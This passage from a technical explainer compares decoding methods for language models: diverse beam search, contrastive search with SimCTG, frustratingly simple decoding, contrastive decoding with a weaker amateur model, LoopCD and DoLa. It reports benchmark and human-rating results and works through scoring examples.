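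*Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) scores the variety of the whole set at each step instead of comparing groups in order, and it did slightly better than diverse beam search in translation. On the Gemma prompts, its outputs were as varied as those from sampling, but their average log-probability fell to −161.8, meaning the model considered the text very unlikely.

Diverse beam search looks better on tasks with checkable answers. Shi, Cui and colleagues measured how often a list of outputs contained at least one correct answer, on nine benchmarks of reasoning, question answering and translation. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, diverse beam search was often second only to their own method, and came close to that method in translation. This is consistent with the Gemma result, because a list can be fairly uniform and still contain a right answer, especially if probable answers are often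 right. The comparison is also based on the number of outputs, not the amount of computation, and a group that keeps three partial texts needs about three times as many model runs as one sample.

The case for diverse beams is therefore strongest when answers are short and checkable, as in Salnikov and colleagues' system. For varied prose, sampling is simpler and gives more variety. Diverse beams are also poor for estimating a model's confidence; *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) found that ordinary beams did better.

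### Candidates for training

Some training methods also need varied outputs. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train reasoning models, generates several answers to the same prompt, scores them and makes the above-average ones more likely. If every answer gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt. Training can make identical scores more common. In *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), the scores of three sampled answers to a question differed 45.4% of the time before GRPO and only 10.8% afterwards.

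Shi, Cui and colleagues used diverse beam search to generate these answers when training Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-1B on GSM8K and summarisation. It consistently produced better models than temperature sampling, though their own method did better still. However, GRPO's calculations assume that the answers are sampled randomly from the model, and beams are not. *LocalSUG* (2026), a query-suggestion system, still trains on ordinary beams so that training more closely matches how it generates suggestions in use.

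Other researchers get variety by branching. *Lookahead Tree-Based Rollouts for Enhanced Trajectory-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts new branches where the model is uncertain and discards those that turn out alike. According to *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the method compares each branch with its parent after 20, 30 and 50 tokens. This is a better test than comparing them at a single step, because two texts can differ by one word and then continue in the same way.

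Asking the model to avoid its earlier answers is less dependable. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) found that this consistently improved results in evidence search but consistently worsened them in software repair.

Branching once, early in the output, may provide much of the benefit. Vijayakumar and colleagues noticed that the first few words largely determine how varied a list will be. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) tested a similar idea on two models of at most a billion parameters, varying only the first token of the reasoning among the eight most likely. With 8 to 32 attempts per problem, this method solved more problems than sampling at temperatures of 1.3 or 1.6 and largely preserved the accuracy of a single attempt.

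## How does contrastive search prevent repetition?

Contrastive search uses a single model and penalises each candidate token for its similarity to the text so far, whereas diverse beam search penalises similarity between several texts. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (Su, Lan and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as a remedy for repetition in open-ended writing.

At each step, the method takes the k most probable tokens, usually 3 to 10, and picks the one with the highest score:

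score(v) = (1 − α) P(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − α max s(hᵥ, hⱼ)

Here hᵥ is the model's last-layer vector for candidate v, and hⱼ is the vector for an earlier token j. The function s is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The maximum runs over all earlier tokens, including those in the prompt. The setting α, between 0 and 1, controls the strength of the penalty. If α is 0 or k is 1, the method becomes greedy decoding.

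If α is 0.6, a token with a probability of 0.5 and a maximum similarity of 0.9 to any earlier token scores 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.9 = −0.34. A token with a probability of 0.3 and a maximum similarity of 0.5 scores 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.18, so contrastive search selects it.

At this setting, the less probable token is chosen only if its similarity is lower by more than two-thirds of the difference in probability. If the probabilities were 0.95 and 0.03, the similarities would have to differ by more than 0.61. The model can therefore still repeat a name when that name's probability is close to 1. The penalty is also less effective against an established loop, where every token has a probability close to 1, so it has to take effect before repetition has raised the probabilities. For the same reason, it should change the output of instruction-tuned models less.

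### Why the vectors must be spread out

The penalty affects the choice only if it differs between candidates. It differs little when a model's vectors are anisotropic, meaning they crowd into a narrow cone, rather than isotropic, meaning they spread out in all directions. In GPT-2, Su and colleagues found similarities above 0.95 between the tokens of a sentence. If the two candidates above had similarities of 0.96 and 0.95, they would score −0.376 and −0.45, and contrastive search would choose the more probable one, as greedy decoding does.

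Su and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model to spread its vectors out. Their training method, SimCTG, adds a second loss to the usual one. For each pair of positions i and j in a text, it is

max(0, ρ − 1 + s(hᵢ, hⱼ))

They set ρ to 0.5, so a pair adds to the loss only if its similarity is above 0.5. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles, using the 117-million-parameter GPT-2. In the table, diversity is the share of two-token sequences in a text that are distinct, multiplied by the same shares for three- and four-token sequences.

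| Fine-tuning | Decoding | Diversity | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 4% | 3 |
| Ordinary | Contrastive search | 24% | 18 |
| Ordinary | Top-p sampling | 94% | 90 |
| SimCTG | Greedy | 5% | 5 |
| SimCTG | Contrastive search | 95% | 94 |
| SimCTG | Top-p sampling | 94% | 92 |

Five raters also scored continuations of 200 prompts on a scale of 1 to 5. With SimCTG, contrastive search beat top-p sampling on coherence (3.25 to 2.96) and fluency (3.57 to 3.34), and tied with it on informativeness. Without SimCTG, contrastive search scored 2.29 on fluency.

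Su and colleagues argue that token vectors crowded too close together are an underlying cause of repetition. The greedy decoding results count against this, because repetition was almost as high after SimCTG training as before. Isotropy, meaning that the vectors are spread out, seems to be necessary for the penalty to work, but it does not stop loops by itself.

### Most models need no extra training

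Fine-tuning a very large model is expensive, and most models turned out not to need it. *Contrastive Search Is What You Need For Neural Text Generation* (Su and Collier, 2022) tested 38 models in 16 languages, with 117 million to 30 billion parameters, and measured isotropy as 1 minus the average similarity between the tokens of a text. Only the small and medium English versions of GPT-2 were clearly anisotropic, scoring 0.25 or less, and earlier studies had focused on the small one. In those two models, the penalty was nearly the same for every candidate.

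*Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) takes the opposite view and reports crowded vectors even in Transformers trained on images and audio. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Su and Collier count a model as isotropic at scores not far above 0.5. The vectors in such a model still have an average similarity of nearly 0.5, whereas evenly spread vectors would average close to zero. Contrastive search only needs the vectors to be spread out enough to tell the candidates apart.

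Contrastive search does not prevent repetition in every model. *A Frustratingly Simple Decoding Method for Neural Text Generation* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) reports diversity scores of 1% to 3% for contrastive search on GPT-2 Medium, as Su and Collier's result would predict. But it also reports scores of 4% in Japanese and 7% in Chinese with BLOOM-7b, a multilingual model, compared with 56% and 75% for human-written text.

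Where contrastive search works, people like the results. Su and Collier ran it on GPT-2 Large without extra training, and its diversity (92.5%) and MAUVE (87.3) were close to those of top-p sampling (93.6% and 87.9). Five raters compared continuations of 200 prompts and preferred contrastive search 64.2% of the time and top-p sampling 20.3%. In the comparison with human-written text, they preferred contrastive search 19.9% of the time and the human text 22.2%, and the rest were ties.

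In 12 of the 16 languages, raters again had no significant preference between contrastive search and human writing. But those continuations had at most 64 tokens, which leaves little room for a text to become repetitive or incoherent. Yang and colleagues found that the diversity of text generated with contrastive search fell sharply as they increased its length from 256 to 768 tokens.

Su and Collier also tested contrastive search on closed-ended tasks. On HumanEval, a 2-billion-parameter code model solved 22.0% of the problems with contrastive search, 18.9% with beam search and 11.0% with top-p sampling. The lead over beam search is only five problems, and they gave no result for greedy decoding. In German–English translation with a 2.7-billion-parameter model, beam search scored slightly higher than contrastive search, with 14.6 BLEU against 13.5.

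### When MAUVE and human judges disagree

Su and Xu (2022), in *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding*, compared contrastive search with contrastive decoding, which uses two models. They used GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) as the main model for both methods. Four raters saw pairs of continuations for 150 prompts and chose the continuation in each pair that seemed more likely to have been written by a person.

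| Prompts | MAUVE, contrastive search / contrastive decoding | Raters' preference, contrastive search / contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|
| News | 84.1 / 92.2 | 68.5% / 29.5% |
| Wikipedia | 78.0 / 91.5 | 65.0% / 33.0% |
| Stories | 84.7 / 93.2 | 67.0% / 32.0% |

Contrastive decoding had the higher MAUVE scores on all three sets of prompts, but the raters preferred contrastive search on all of them. One likely reason is that MAUVE compares whole sets of texts, while a rater judges one pair at a time. A method that writes well but in a narrow range of styles can score lower on MAUVE and still win most pairs. Su and Xu also computed MAUVE on only the first 128 tokens of continuations that could run to 256, so the scores don't reflect any repetition that started later.

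Su helped invent contrastive search, so independent evidence is useful. In *Adaptive Contrastive Search*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and colleagues (2024) found a similar disagreement between MAUVE and human raters when they tested DoubleExp, a variant that pushes α towards 0 or 1 at each step. DoubleExp beat ordinary contrastive search on MAUVE for all three kinds of prompt, by 90.7 to 84.1 on news. But raters found ordinary contrastive search more coherent in 48% of pairs and DoubleExp in only 16%. Yang and colleagues' raters compared contrastive search and contrastive decoding with a third method. Contrastive search did better against it, but the difference was much smaller than in Su and Xu's study.

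MAUVE is still useful for detecting serious failures. In Su and Xu's tests, greedy decoding scored between 3 and 14, and no reader would dispute that ranking. MAUVE is much less reliable for choosing between two methods that both produce readable text, so claiming that one is better requires human comparisons.

Su and Xu suggest judging methods by diversity and coherence together. They measure coherence as the average log-probability of the text's tokens under a separate model, and treat higher scores as better. But repetitive loops, which greedy decoding tends to produce, are very predictable, so greedy decoding gets the best coherence score on news, −0.47, against −1.39 for contrastive search and −2.16 for contrastive decoding. A better rule for automatic measures, from Yang and colleagues, is to prefer the score closest to that of human writing.

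### How the two settings change the text

*Decoding Decoded* (Garces Arias, Li and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of α and k. It covers 35 combinations of the two on seven open models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, which continued news, Wikipedia articles and stories. Its summary score, QText, is the harmonic mean of diversity, MAUVE and a rescaled coherence score, so a very low value on any of the three makes QText low. The table shows averages across all models and datasets with k = 5.

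| α | Coherence | Diversity | MAUVE | QText |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.98 | 22.8 | 44.2 | 36.4 |
| 0.4 | −1.39 | 49.0 | 61.4 | 58.0 |
| 0.6 | −1.62 | 69.9 | 73.8 | 72.8 |
| 0.8 | −2.56 | 81.4 | 62.0 | 66.4 |
| 1.0 | −3.93 | 85.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 |
| Human text | −2.74 | 93.3 | 100 | 87.4 |

With a weak penalty, the output resembles that of beam search. At the maximum penalty, α = 1, the method picks whichever of the k candidates is least like the earlier text, regardless of probability, so the result is varied but incoherent. Raising k has a similar effect because it adds improbable tokens that can be chosen for their low similarity alone. With α at 0.6, QText fell from 72.8 at k = 5 to 65.7 at k = 20 and 38.7 at k = 50. A strong penalty therefore works best with few candidates, such as α = 0.8 with k = 3, while a weak one can be used with more, such as α = 0.4 with k = 20.

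No fixed setting of contrastive search matched top-p sampling at p = 0.95, which averaged 85.3, but results varied widely between models. Llama 3.1 8B stayed repetitive under contrastive search, while Mistral 7B scored up to 88.1 on news, slightly above its 87.2 with top-p sampling. Human raters also ranked both methods near the top on Mistral, but they judged continuations of only one prompt per dataset. The study recommends moderate values of α and k, which is reasonable for models that suit contrastive search. It did not test instruction-tuned models.

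A later paper from the same group, *Towards Better Open-Ended Text Generation* (Garces Arias, Blocher et al., 2025), ranked 354 combinations of model and decoding settings by coherence, diversity and perplexity. It left out MAUVE because that metric can't score a single text. Contrastive search came both first (Mistral with α = 0.6 and k = 15) and last (GPT-2 XL with α = 1.0 and k = 20). It accounted for 35 of the 59 decoding settings, so it was likely to appear at both ends, but the gap between them is still a reason to choose α and k carefully.

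Adaptive contrastive search sets the number of candidates (k) and the strength of the penalty (α) automatically at each step. It compares the entropy of the current prediction with the median entropy of earlier steps, and raises both k and α when the model is less certain than usual. When the entropy equals the median, k is 10 and α is 0.5. It averaged 85.7 on QText in *Decoding Decoded*, well above any fixed setting. The human evidence is weaker, since raters in the original study found it more coherent than a fixed setting in 37% of pairs and less coherent in 31%.

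### The cost of looking ahead

Greedy decoding can choose a token from the probabilities alone. Contrastive search also needs a vector for each candidate, which doesn't exist until the model has processed that candidate as part of the text. It therefore has to run the model on each of the k candidates at every step. With k at 5, a 200-token text takes about 1,000 token evaluations instead of 200. The run for the chosen candidate also produces the probabilities for the next step, so those don't need a separate run.

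A GPU can process the candidate extensions together, and Su and colleagues found that the method took about as long as beam search when k and the beam width were both small. Contrastive search must also compare every candidate with every earlier token, which takes more work as the text grows. Hugging Face, which offers the method as add-on code for its Transformers library, suggests an α of 0.3 to 0.8 on its *contrastive search* page and warns that a larger k needs more computation.

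Frustratingly Simple Decoding, which Yang and colleagues propose, avoids looking ahead by penalising repeated word sequences instead of similar vectors. It builds a small table of which tokens have followed which in the text so far, and uses it as an "anti-model" that predicts repetition. Among the six most probable tokens, it picks the one with the highest

score(v) = P(v) − λ A(v)

where P(v) is the model's probability, A(v) is the anti-model's and λ is 3 by default. The anti-model combines counts for sequences of three, two and one tokens, and gives most weight to the longest match.

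Suppose the text already contains "a field of grass", with one token per word, and has now reached "a field of" again. If "grass" is the only token that has followed "of", A("grass") is about 0.99 and the penalty is 2.97. Even a probability of 1 cannot offset that penalty, so almost any other candidate scores higher. For a common word such as "the" that makes up 5% of the text but has never followed "of", the penalty is only 0.15.

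The method needs no internal vectors, so isotropy doesn't matter. On GPT-2 Medium, where contrastive search failed, the method scored 94% to 97% on diversity. It ran about as fast as greedy decoding. Raters preferred it to contrastive search on news, by 45% to 30%, while the two were nearly level on Wikipedia articles and stories. Yang and colleagues also suggest that contrastive search drifts off topic more easily, because it can penalise a word that has never appeared if its vector resembles that of an earlier word. In their example, a story about a musician considering a run for president of Haiti turned into one about his cancelled concert.

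Like the repetition penalty, this method can suppress repetition that a text needs. It heavily penalizes "York" the second time a text reaches "New", and Yang and colleagues accept that names may need no penalty. *GUARD* (Ding, Garces Arias and colleagues, 2025) also replaces similarity with counting. It multiplies a candidate token's probability by a factor below 1 for each earlier appearance, and adjusts the factor according to the model's uncertainty. With a factor of 0.5, three earlier appearances would cut a token's probability to an eighth of its original value, regardless of context.

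## What is gained by subtracting a weaker model's predictions?

Contrastive decoding takes its penalty from a second, weaker model. Li and colleagues call the strong model the expert and the weak one the amateur, and give each possible next token v the score

score(v) = log Pₑ(v) − log Pₐ(v)

where Pₑ is the expert's probability and Pₐ the amateur's. The method relies on small models having the same faults as large ones, only worse. When both models give a repeated word the highest probability, the expert usually leaves more probability for other words, so the subtraction hurts the repeated word most.

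Li and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia text. Under the expert model, repetitive text had a higher average log-probability per token (−0.79) than human-written text (−3.20), but the average contrastive score was higher for the human-written text (0.62) than for the repetitive text (0.21).

### The plausibility constraint

The difference alone is a poor score, as a small example shows.

| Token | Expert's probability | Amateur's probability | Score |
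|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 5.30 |

C has by far the highest score because its probability under the expert is 200 times its probability under the amateur, but its expert probability is only 2%. The plausibility constraint discards any token whose expert probability is below a fraction α of the top token's. (This α is unrelated to the one in contrastive search.) With α at 0.1, the cut-off is 0.05, which excludes C and leaves B with the highest score.

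In a more extreme, real example from Li and colleagues, the expert gave the absurd token "NetMessage" a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the amateur gave it 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so it received the highest score of any token.

The constraint also prevents the opposite error, in which an obviously right token loses because both models give it a high probability. After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score was only 0.0006 and many worse tokens scored higher. But if the expert gives its top token more than about 91%, the other tokens share less than 9% and none can reach a tenth of the top one, so only the top token remains and the amateur has no influence. Below that level, the top token can still lose, for example when the expert gives it 0.80 and another token 0.10.

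Removing the constraint cut MAUVE from 92 to 1 with GPT-2 XL as the expert.

### Results in open-ended writing

Li and colleagues generated 256-token continuations of news, Wikipedia articles and stories, using beam search with a width of 5. The experts included GPT-2 XL and OPT-13B, and the amateur was the smallest model in the same family. Human raters compared these continuations with ones produced by top-p sampling at p = 0.95. The table leaves out ties.

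| Expert and prompts | More coherent, contrastive / top-p | More fluent, contrastive / top-p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, Wikipedia | 71.4% / 20.2% | 54.8% / 36.9% |
| GPT-2 XL, news | 70.8% / 25.0% | 58.3% / 29.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, stories | 63.6% / 31.8% | 40.4% / 49.0% |
| OPT-13B, Wikipedia | 55.6% / 24.2% | 41.9% / 38.4% |
| OPT-13B, news | 58.5% / 19.5% | 51.8% / 35.9% |
| OPT-13B, stories | 61.6% / 28.3% | 44.9% / 25.8% |

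The gain in coherence is large and consistent, while the gain in fluency is smaller and reverses for stories with GPT-2 XL. These comparisons did not include contrastive search, which Su and Xu's raters later preferred. Coherence here means staying on topic, so a coherent text can still be false. One sample continues an article about a 1991 *Sonic the Hedgehog* game and stays on topic, but calls the game a successor to *Sonic 3 & Knuckles*, which came out in 1994.

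The method did not help with summarisation. Li and colleagues tried a small summarisation model as the amateur and got lower scores than with ordinary beam search. They attribute this to the small model's most probable summaries already being good, which leaves no errors for the subtraction to remove.

### A weighted version for reasoning

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, changed the formula so that the strength of the subtraction can vary:

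score(v) = (1 + β) sₑ(v) − β sₐ(v)

sₑ and sₐ are the two models' logits, and the plausibility constraint still applies. The probabilities are proportional to Pₑ(v) × (Pₑ(v) / Pₐ(v))^β. If β is zero, the amateur has no effect, and as β grows, the ranking approaches that of the original formula. In the example above, A's score stays at 0.50 for any β because the two models agree on it. B's score is 0.30 × 3^β, which is 0.39 at β = 0.25 and 0.52 at β = 0.5, so B ranks above A only at the higher setting.

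The formula can also be read as extrapolating from the amateur's log-probability through the expert's and past it by a fraction β of the distance between them. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (2024) uses this reading to treat the result as an estimate of what a huge, hypothetical model would predict. If this is right, the method should help where larger models are reliably better and overshoot where they are not.

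O'Brien and Lewis used the first LLaMA models, without instruction tuning, as experts. The amateur was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. They chose the highest-scoring token at each step and put eight worked examples in the prompt. The table shows GSM8K accuracy.

| Expert | β = 0 (greedy) | β = 0.25 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 10.7% | 11.5% | 13.6% | 11.0% |
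| LLaMA-13B | 17.0% | 21.0% | 22.9% | 20.4% |
| LLaMA-30B | 35.2% | 40.0% | 43.4% | 42.0% |
| LLaMA-65B | 51.0% | 57.7% | 56.8% | 44.6% |

A gain of six points or more for the largest model is well beyond chance variation. The plausibility constraint alone can't explain it, because the constraint never removes the top token, which is the one greedy decoding picks. Under sampling, the constraint does affect results by itself, and *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) attributes much of the apparent benefit in vision-language models to it. O'Brien and Lewis found that the constraint alone helped when they sampled one solution but not when they took a majority vote over many. The full method raised the majority-vote score from 68.0% to 74.0% with 20 samples.

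Results on other tasks were mixed. With the 65-billion-parameter expert and β at 0.5, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 71.9% on ASDiv, another set of arithmetic word problems, but fell from 69.1% to 67.8% on the similar SVAMP. On MATH, a much harder set, it barely changed (10.6% to 10.3%). Without worked reasoning in the prompt, accuracy didn't improve consistently even on GSM8K. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that subtraction can't help with problems well beyond the expert's ability, because the expert has little advantage over the weaker model on them to amplify.

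Smaller experts generally got worse at commonsense questions. The 30-billion-parameter model fell from 66.4% to 62.8% on CommonsenseQA. Factual recall also fell slightly, from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA. But the method helped with ranking ready-made answers on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible ending to a short passage. The largest model rose from 84.2% to 88.0% at β = 1.

### Fewer copied phrases, more arithmetic slips

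To find out where the GSM8K gains came from, O'Brien and Lewis sorted the errors on 100 random questions by hand. With contrastive decoding, 20 answers left out a step and 21 showed a misunderstanding of the problem, compared with 22 and 24 with greedy decoding. Arithmetic errors rose from 4 to 8, and total errors fell from 54 to 52. These differences are too small to prove much, but a separate test on bare calculations supports the arithmetic result, since accuracy with contrastive decoding was the same or slightly lower for all four experts.

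The evidence on copying is stronger because it comes from 26,000 sampled solutions. Solutions from contrastive decoding repeated less of the question's wording, though they were about as long as the others (217 characters against 215) and followed the format of the examples about as often. Restating the question adds no information, so less copying could leave more room for reasoning. It could also be a by-product, and the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

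### Why another team measured losses

Chuang and colleagues compared contrastive decoding with DoLa and found that it lowered GSM8K scores. LLaMA-13B fell from 16.7% to 9.1%, LLaMA-33B from 33.8% to 28.4% and LLaMA-65B from 51.2% to 44.0%. The baselines nearly match O'Brien and Lewis's, so the difference in results must come from how the two teams applied the method. Chuang and colleagues used LLaMA-7B as the amateur and the original formula, without weights.

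Using a larger amateur and raising β both lower the score. When O'Brien and Lewis replaced their small amateur with a fully trained LLaMA-7B, the largest expert's score dropped from 56.8% to 49.9%, just below greedy decoding. When they kept the small amateur but raised β to 1, the score dropped to 44.6%, almost exactly what Chuang and colleagues measured.

Dividing the weighted score by 1 + β makes the formulas easier to compare and doesn't change the ranking. The amateur's weight is then β/(1 + β), which is one third at β = 0.5 and one half at β = 1, compared with 1 in the original formula. O'Brien and Lewis also tried equal weights for the two models but dropped them because the results were worse.

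Suppose the expert and the amateur both give the correct next digit a probability of 0.70, while the expert gives a wrong digit 0.10 and the amateur gives it 0.05. The wrong digit passes the constraint. Under the original formula it scores 0.69 and the correct digit scores 0, so the wrong digit is chosen. With β at 0.5, the correct digit keeps its 0.70 and the wrong one gets 0.14. A more capable amateur matches the expert on more of the easy digits, which creates more chances for this error.

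Chuang and colleagues later tried the original formula with amateurs as small as 1.3 billion parameters. The smallest worked better as an amateur than LLaMA-7B, and LLaMA-33B scored 34.9%, slightly above its baseline. But LLaMA-65B stayed below 48% with every amateur, which suggests that the formula contributed more to its loss than the amateur's size did. The comparison with O'Brien and Lewis's results is imperfect, because their amateur was trained on the expert's own data, while these small amateurs came from other projects. Chuang and colleagues also applied a repetition penalty, but it slightly helped contrastive decoding, so it can't explain the losses.

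### Choosing an amateur

The two models must share a vocabulary, as *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) specifies, because the method subtracts the amateur's score for each token from the expert's score for the same token. If the expert treats "unicorn" as a single token and the amateur splits it in two, the amateur has no score for that token to subtract. In practice, the amateur usually comes from the same model family as the expert.

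The subtracted model (the amateur) must be weaker than the main model (the expert) but make similar mistakes. Li and colleagues got the best text by pairing the largest expert in a model family with the smallest amateur. Using the same model for both roles gave highly repetitive text because there was nothing to contrast. A very crude amateur, which predicted each word from only the two before it, reached a MAUVE of just 73 because its mistakes were too unlike the expert's for subtracting them to help much.

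The amateur's skill seems to matter more than its size. O'Brien and Lewis used copies of LLaMA-7B saved partway through training as amateurs for the 65-billion-parameter expert. The expert scored 57.0% on GSM8K with a copy that had seen 10% of the training data and 56.8% with one that had seen 23%, as good as with the much smaller amateur. Only the fully trained copy hurt performance. *EpiCoDe* (2025) similarly contrasts versions of one model that differ in how much fine-tuning data they have seen.

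### What the second model costs

O'Brien and Lewis estimate that a 1.5-billion-parameter amateur adds only 3.25% to the arithmetic operations of a 65-billion-parameter expert, but an amateur can slow decoding by much more than that. In *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) timed Llama 3.1 8B with a 1-billion-parameter amateur on a current GPU. The expert took 6.95 milliseconds per step and the amateur took 3.83, although the amateur has only about an eighth of the parameters. Ordinary decoding ran about 1.3 times as fast as contrastive decoding. The second model also takes up memory.

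Liu and colleagues reduce the delay with speculative decoding, in which a very small network predicts several tokens ahead and the large models check them all in one run. The expert and amateur still determine the result, so the text has the same distribution as in ordinary contrastive decoding. With 8-billion-parameter experts, the method was on average 1.65 to 1.95 times as fast. Using speculative decoding with the expert alone is faster still. On GSM8K, this reached 2.55 times the speed of ordinary contrastive decoding, compared with 1.75 times for the accelerated contrastive version.

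Their measurements also show that the two models differ little at most steps. Across several pairs of Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, the expert's and amateur's probabilities for the chosen token differed by a factor of less than 2.7 at 81% of positions. Much of the amateur's computation therefore goes into tokens on which it has limited influence.

### Weak predictions from the same model

Several methods avoid the second model by using a weakened version of the expert as the amateur. O'Brien and Lewis tried prompting the expert with worked examples that had wrong answers. Subtracting this amateur's predictions raised LLaMA-65B's GSM8K score only from 51.0% to 52.0%, probably because the bad examples didn't weaken the model enough. It still solved 41.3% of the problems with them in the prompt. *PruneCD* (2025) instead removes some of the model's layers, and DoLa uses a prediction from an earlier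 layer.

In *Thinking by Subtraction*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) hide part of the context instead. Their method keeps a second copy of the text, with neutral placeholders in place of tokens that the model had predicted confidently. It subtracts the prediction made from this copy only at steps where the model is unusually uncertain. Qwen3-8B's average accuracy over eight sampled runs rose from 67.9% to 71.7% on AIME 2025, but they had tuned the method's thresholds on that test. With the same thresholds, it rose from 44.6% to 47.9% on HMMT 2025, another maths competition. This is useful evidence that contrast can help a reasoning model, though the method samples its tokens and so isn't deterministic.

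### LoopCD

Looped language models offer a ready-made amateur. They pass each token's vector through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token, so the prediction after an early pass is a rougher version of the final one. Yu, So and Park (2026), in *LoopCD*, score each token as

score(v) = log P_final(v) − λ log P_early(v)

The plausibility constraint stays at 0.1, and λ ranges from 0.1 to 0.3. A λ of 0.3 ranks tokens as β = 0.43 would in O'Brien and Lewis's formula, so the subtraction is similarly mild. The early prediction reuses computation the model has already done, and decoding ran at 98% to 99% of greedy speed.

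Yu and colleagues tested two looped models, Huginn-0125, which makes 32 passes, and Ouro-1.4B, which makes four. They also built a control, NoiseCD, to check whether subtracting any damaged prediction would work. NoiseCD adds random noise to the final vector and subtracts the prediction made from that noisy vector. MBPP is a set of short Python tasks, and StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions that need several facts.

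| Model and test | Greedy | NoiseCD | LoopCD, best setting per test | LoopCD, one fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, GSM8K | 33.2% | 33.4% | 36.6% | 36.4% |
| Huginn, HumanEval | 24.4% | 23.8% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Huginn, MBPP | 40.7% | 42.6% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| Huginn, StrategyQA | 54.0% | 53.1% | 55.2% | 55.2% |
| Ouro, GSM8K | 78.7% | 77.0% | 81.1% | 79.8% |
| Ouro, HumanEval | 69.5% | 72.0% | 74.4% | 71.3% |
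| Ouro, MBPP | 72.8% | 71.2% | 74.6% | 72.8% |
| Ouro, StrategyQA | 64.0% | 64.7% | 66.8% | 64.7% |

LoopCD's results on Huginn are convincing. The gains on GSM8K and HumanEval remain when LoopCD uses one fixed setting, and they recurred when Yu and colleagues averaged over four random starting states. NoiseCD gave no such gains on those two tests. The evidence on Ouro is weaker because the headline results use the best of several LoopCD settings for each test, while NoiseCD used one setting throughout. When LoopCD is also limited to one setting, the two methods score about the same on StrategyQA, and NoiseCD scores slightly higher on HumanEval.

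Most of LoopCD's effect comes from a minority of tokens. Yu and colleagues call a token hard if the model's lead for its final choice peaked at an earlier pass and then shrank markedly. About 11% of Huginn's tokens on GSM8K were hard, and many were numbers, operators or words that open a new step. LoopCD changed the top choice at 8.8% of hard tokens and 0.8% of the rest. Applying it only to hard tokens gave 2.5 of the 3.2 points that LoopCD gained with a fixed setting.

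In one solution, greedy decoding calculated that ten ducks eat 35 pounds of insects a week, then multiplied by 7 to get the daily amount. LoopCD correctly divided by 7 to get 5. In another, greedy decoding correctly wrote 43 × 3 = 129, but LoopCD wrote 1,293. After the "1", both the early and the final pass ranked "2" highest, but the early pass gave it a slightly higher probability. The subtraction therefore penalised the correct digit, and LoopCD chose a comma instead. The plausibility constraint did not prevent this error. On GSM8K with Huginn, LoopCD corrected about three wrong answers for every two right answers it made wrong.

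## How does DoLa use a model's own layers?

DoLa takes its weak prediction from an earlier layer of an ordinary model, so it needs neither a second model nor a looped one. Chuang and colleagues designed it to reduce false statements, whereas Li and colleagues had designed contrastive decoding to produce fluent, coherent writing.

### Reading a prediction early

A model normally applies its output head only to the last layer's vector. The vectors from the other layers have the same length, so the same head can turn any of them into logits, and softmax turns those into probabilities:

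qⱼ = softmax(head(hⱼ))

Here hⱼ is the vector for the latest token after layer j, and h₀ is that vector before any layer has processed it. The prediction read from hⱼ is qⱼ, and reading predictions this way is called early exit.

The head isn't trained to read these intermediate vectors, but it can still do so reasonably well because each layer adds its result to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so the vector tends to change gradually. Layer 0 can be a problem in models that use the same matrix for the input vectors and the output head, because the layer 0 prediction mostly repeats the token the model has just read. Chuang and colleagues left layer 0 out for MPT-7B, a model of this kind.

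### The algorithm

At each step, DoLa does the following:

1. Compute the final layer's prediction and the early predictions from a set of candidate layers.
2. Pick the candidate layer whose prediction differs most from the final one.
3. Score each token by its log-probability at the final layer minus its log-probability at the chosen layer.
4. Discard tokens that fail the plausibility constraint, with the cut-off at a tenth of the top token's final probability.
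5. Apply a repetition penalty of 1.2 and take the token with the highest score.

The difference in step 2 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two predictions P and Q with average A, it is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(v) log(P(v)/A(v)) + ½ Σ Q(v) log(Q(v)/A(v))

It is zero when the predictions are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they share no tokens.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the method with the capital of Washington state, which is Olympia, although Seattle is better known. The probabilities below are made up and cover two candidate layers.

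| Token | Final layer | Layer 10 | Layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Olympia | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

If all other tokens are counted as one, the divergence from the final layer is 0.096 for layer 10 and 0.012 for layer 20, so DoLa selects layer 10, which has the larger divergence. Seattle then scores log(0.50/0.50) = 0 and Olympia scores log(0.40/0.10) = 1.39. DoLa therefore chooses Olympia, while greedy decoding would choose Seattle.

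The correction works because the wrong answer, Seattle, was already probable at the early layer. If its early probability had also been 0.10, it would have scored 1.61 and won. DoLa can also reject a right answer that is already probable at the early layer, because it subtracts the early prediction at full strength, as the original version of contrastive decoding does.

The repetition penalty matters most in long chains of thought. It raised DoLa's scores on StrategyQA and GSM8K but lowered those of greedy decoding.

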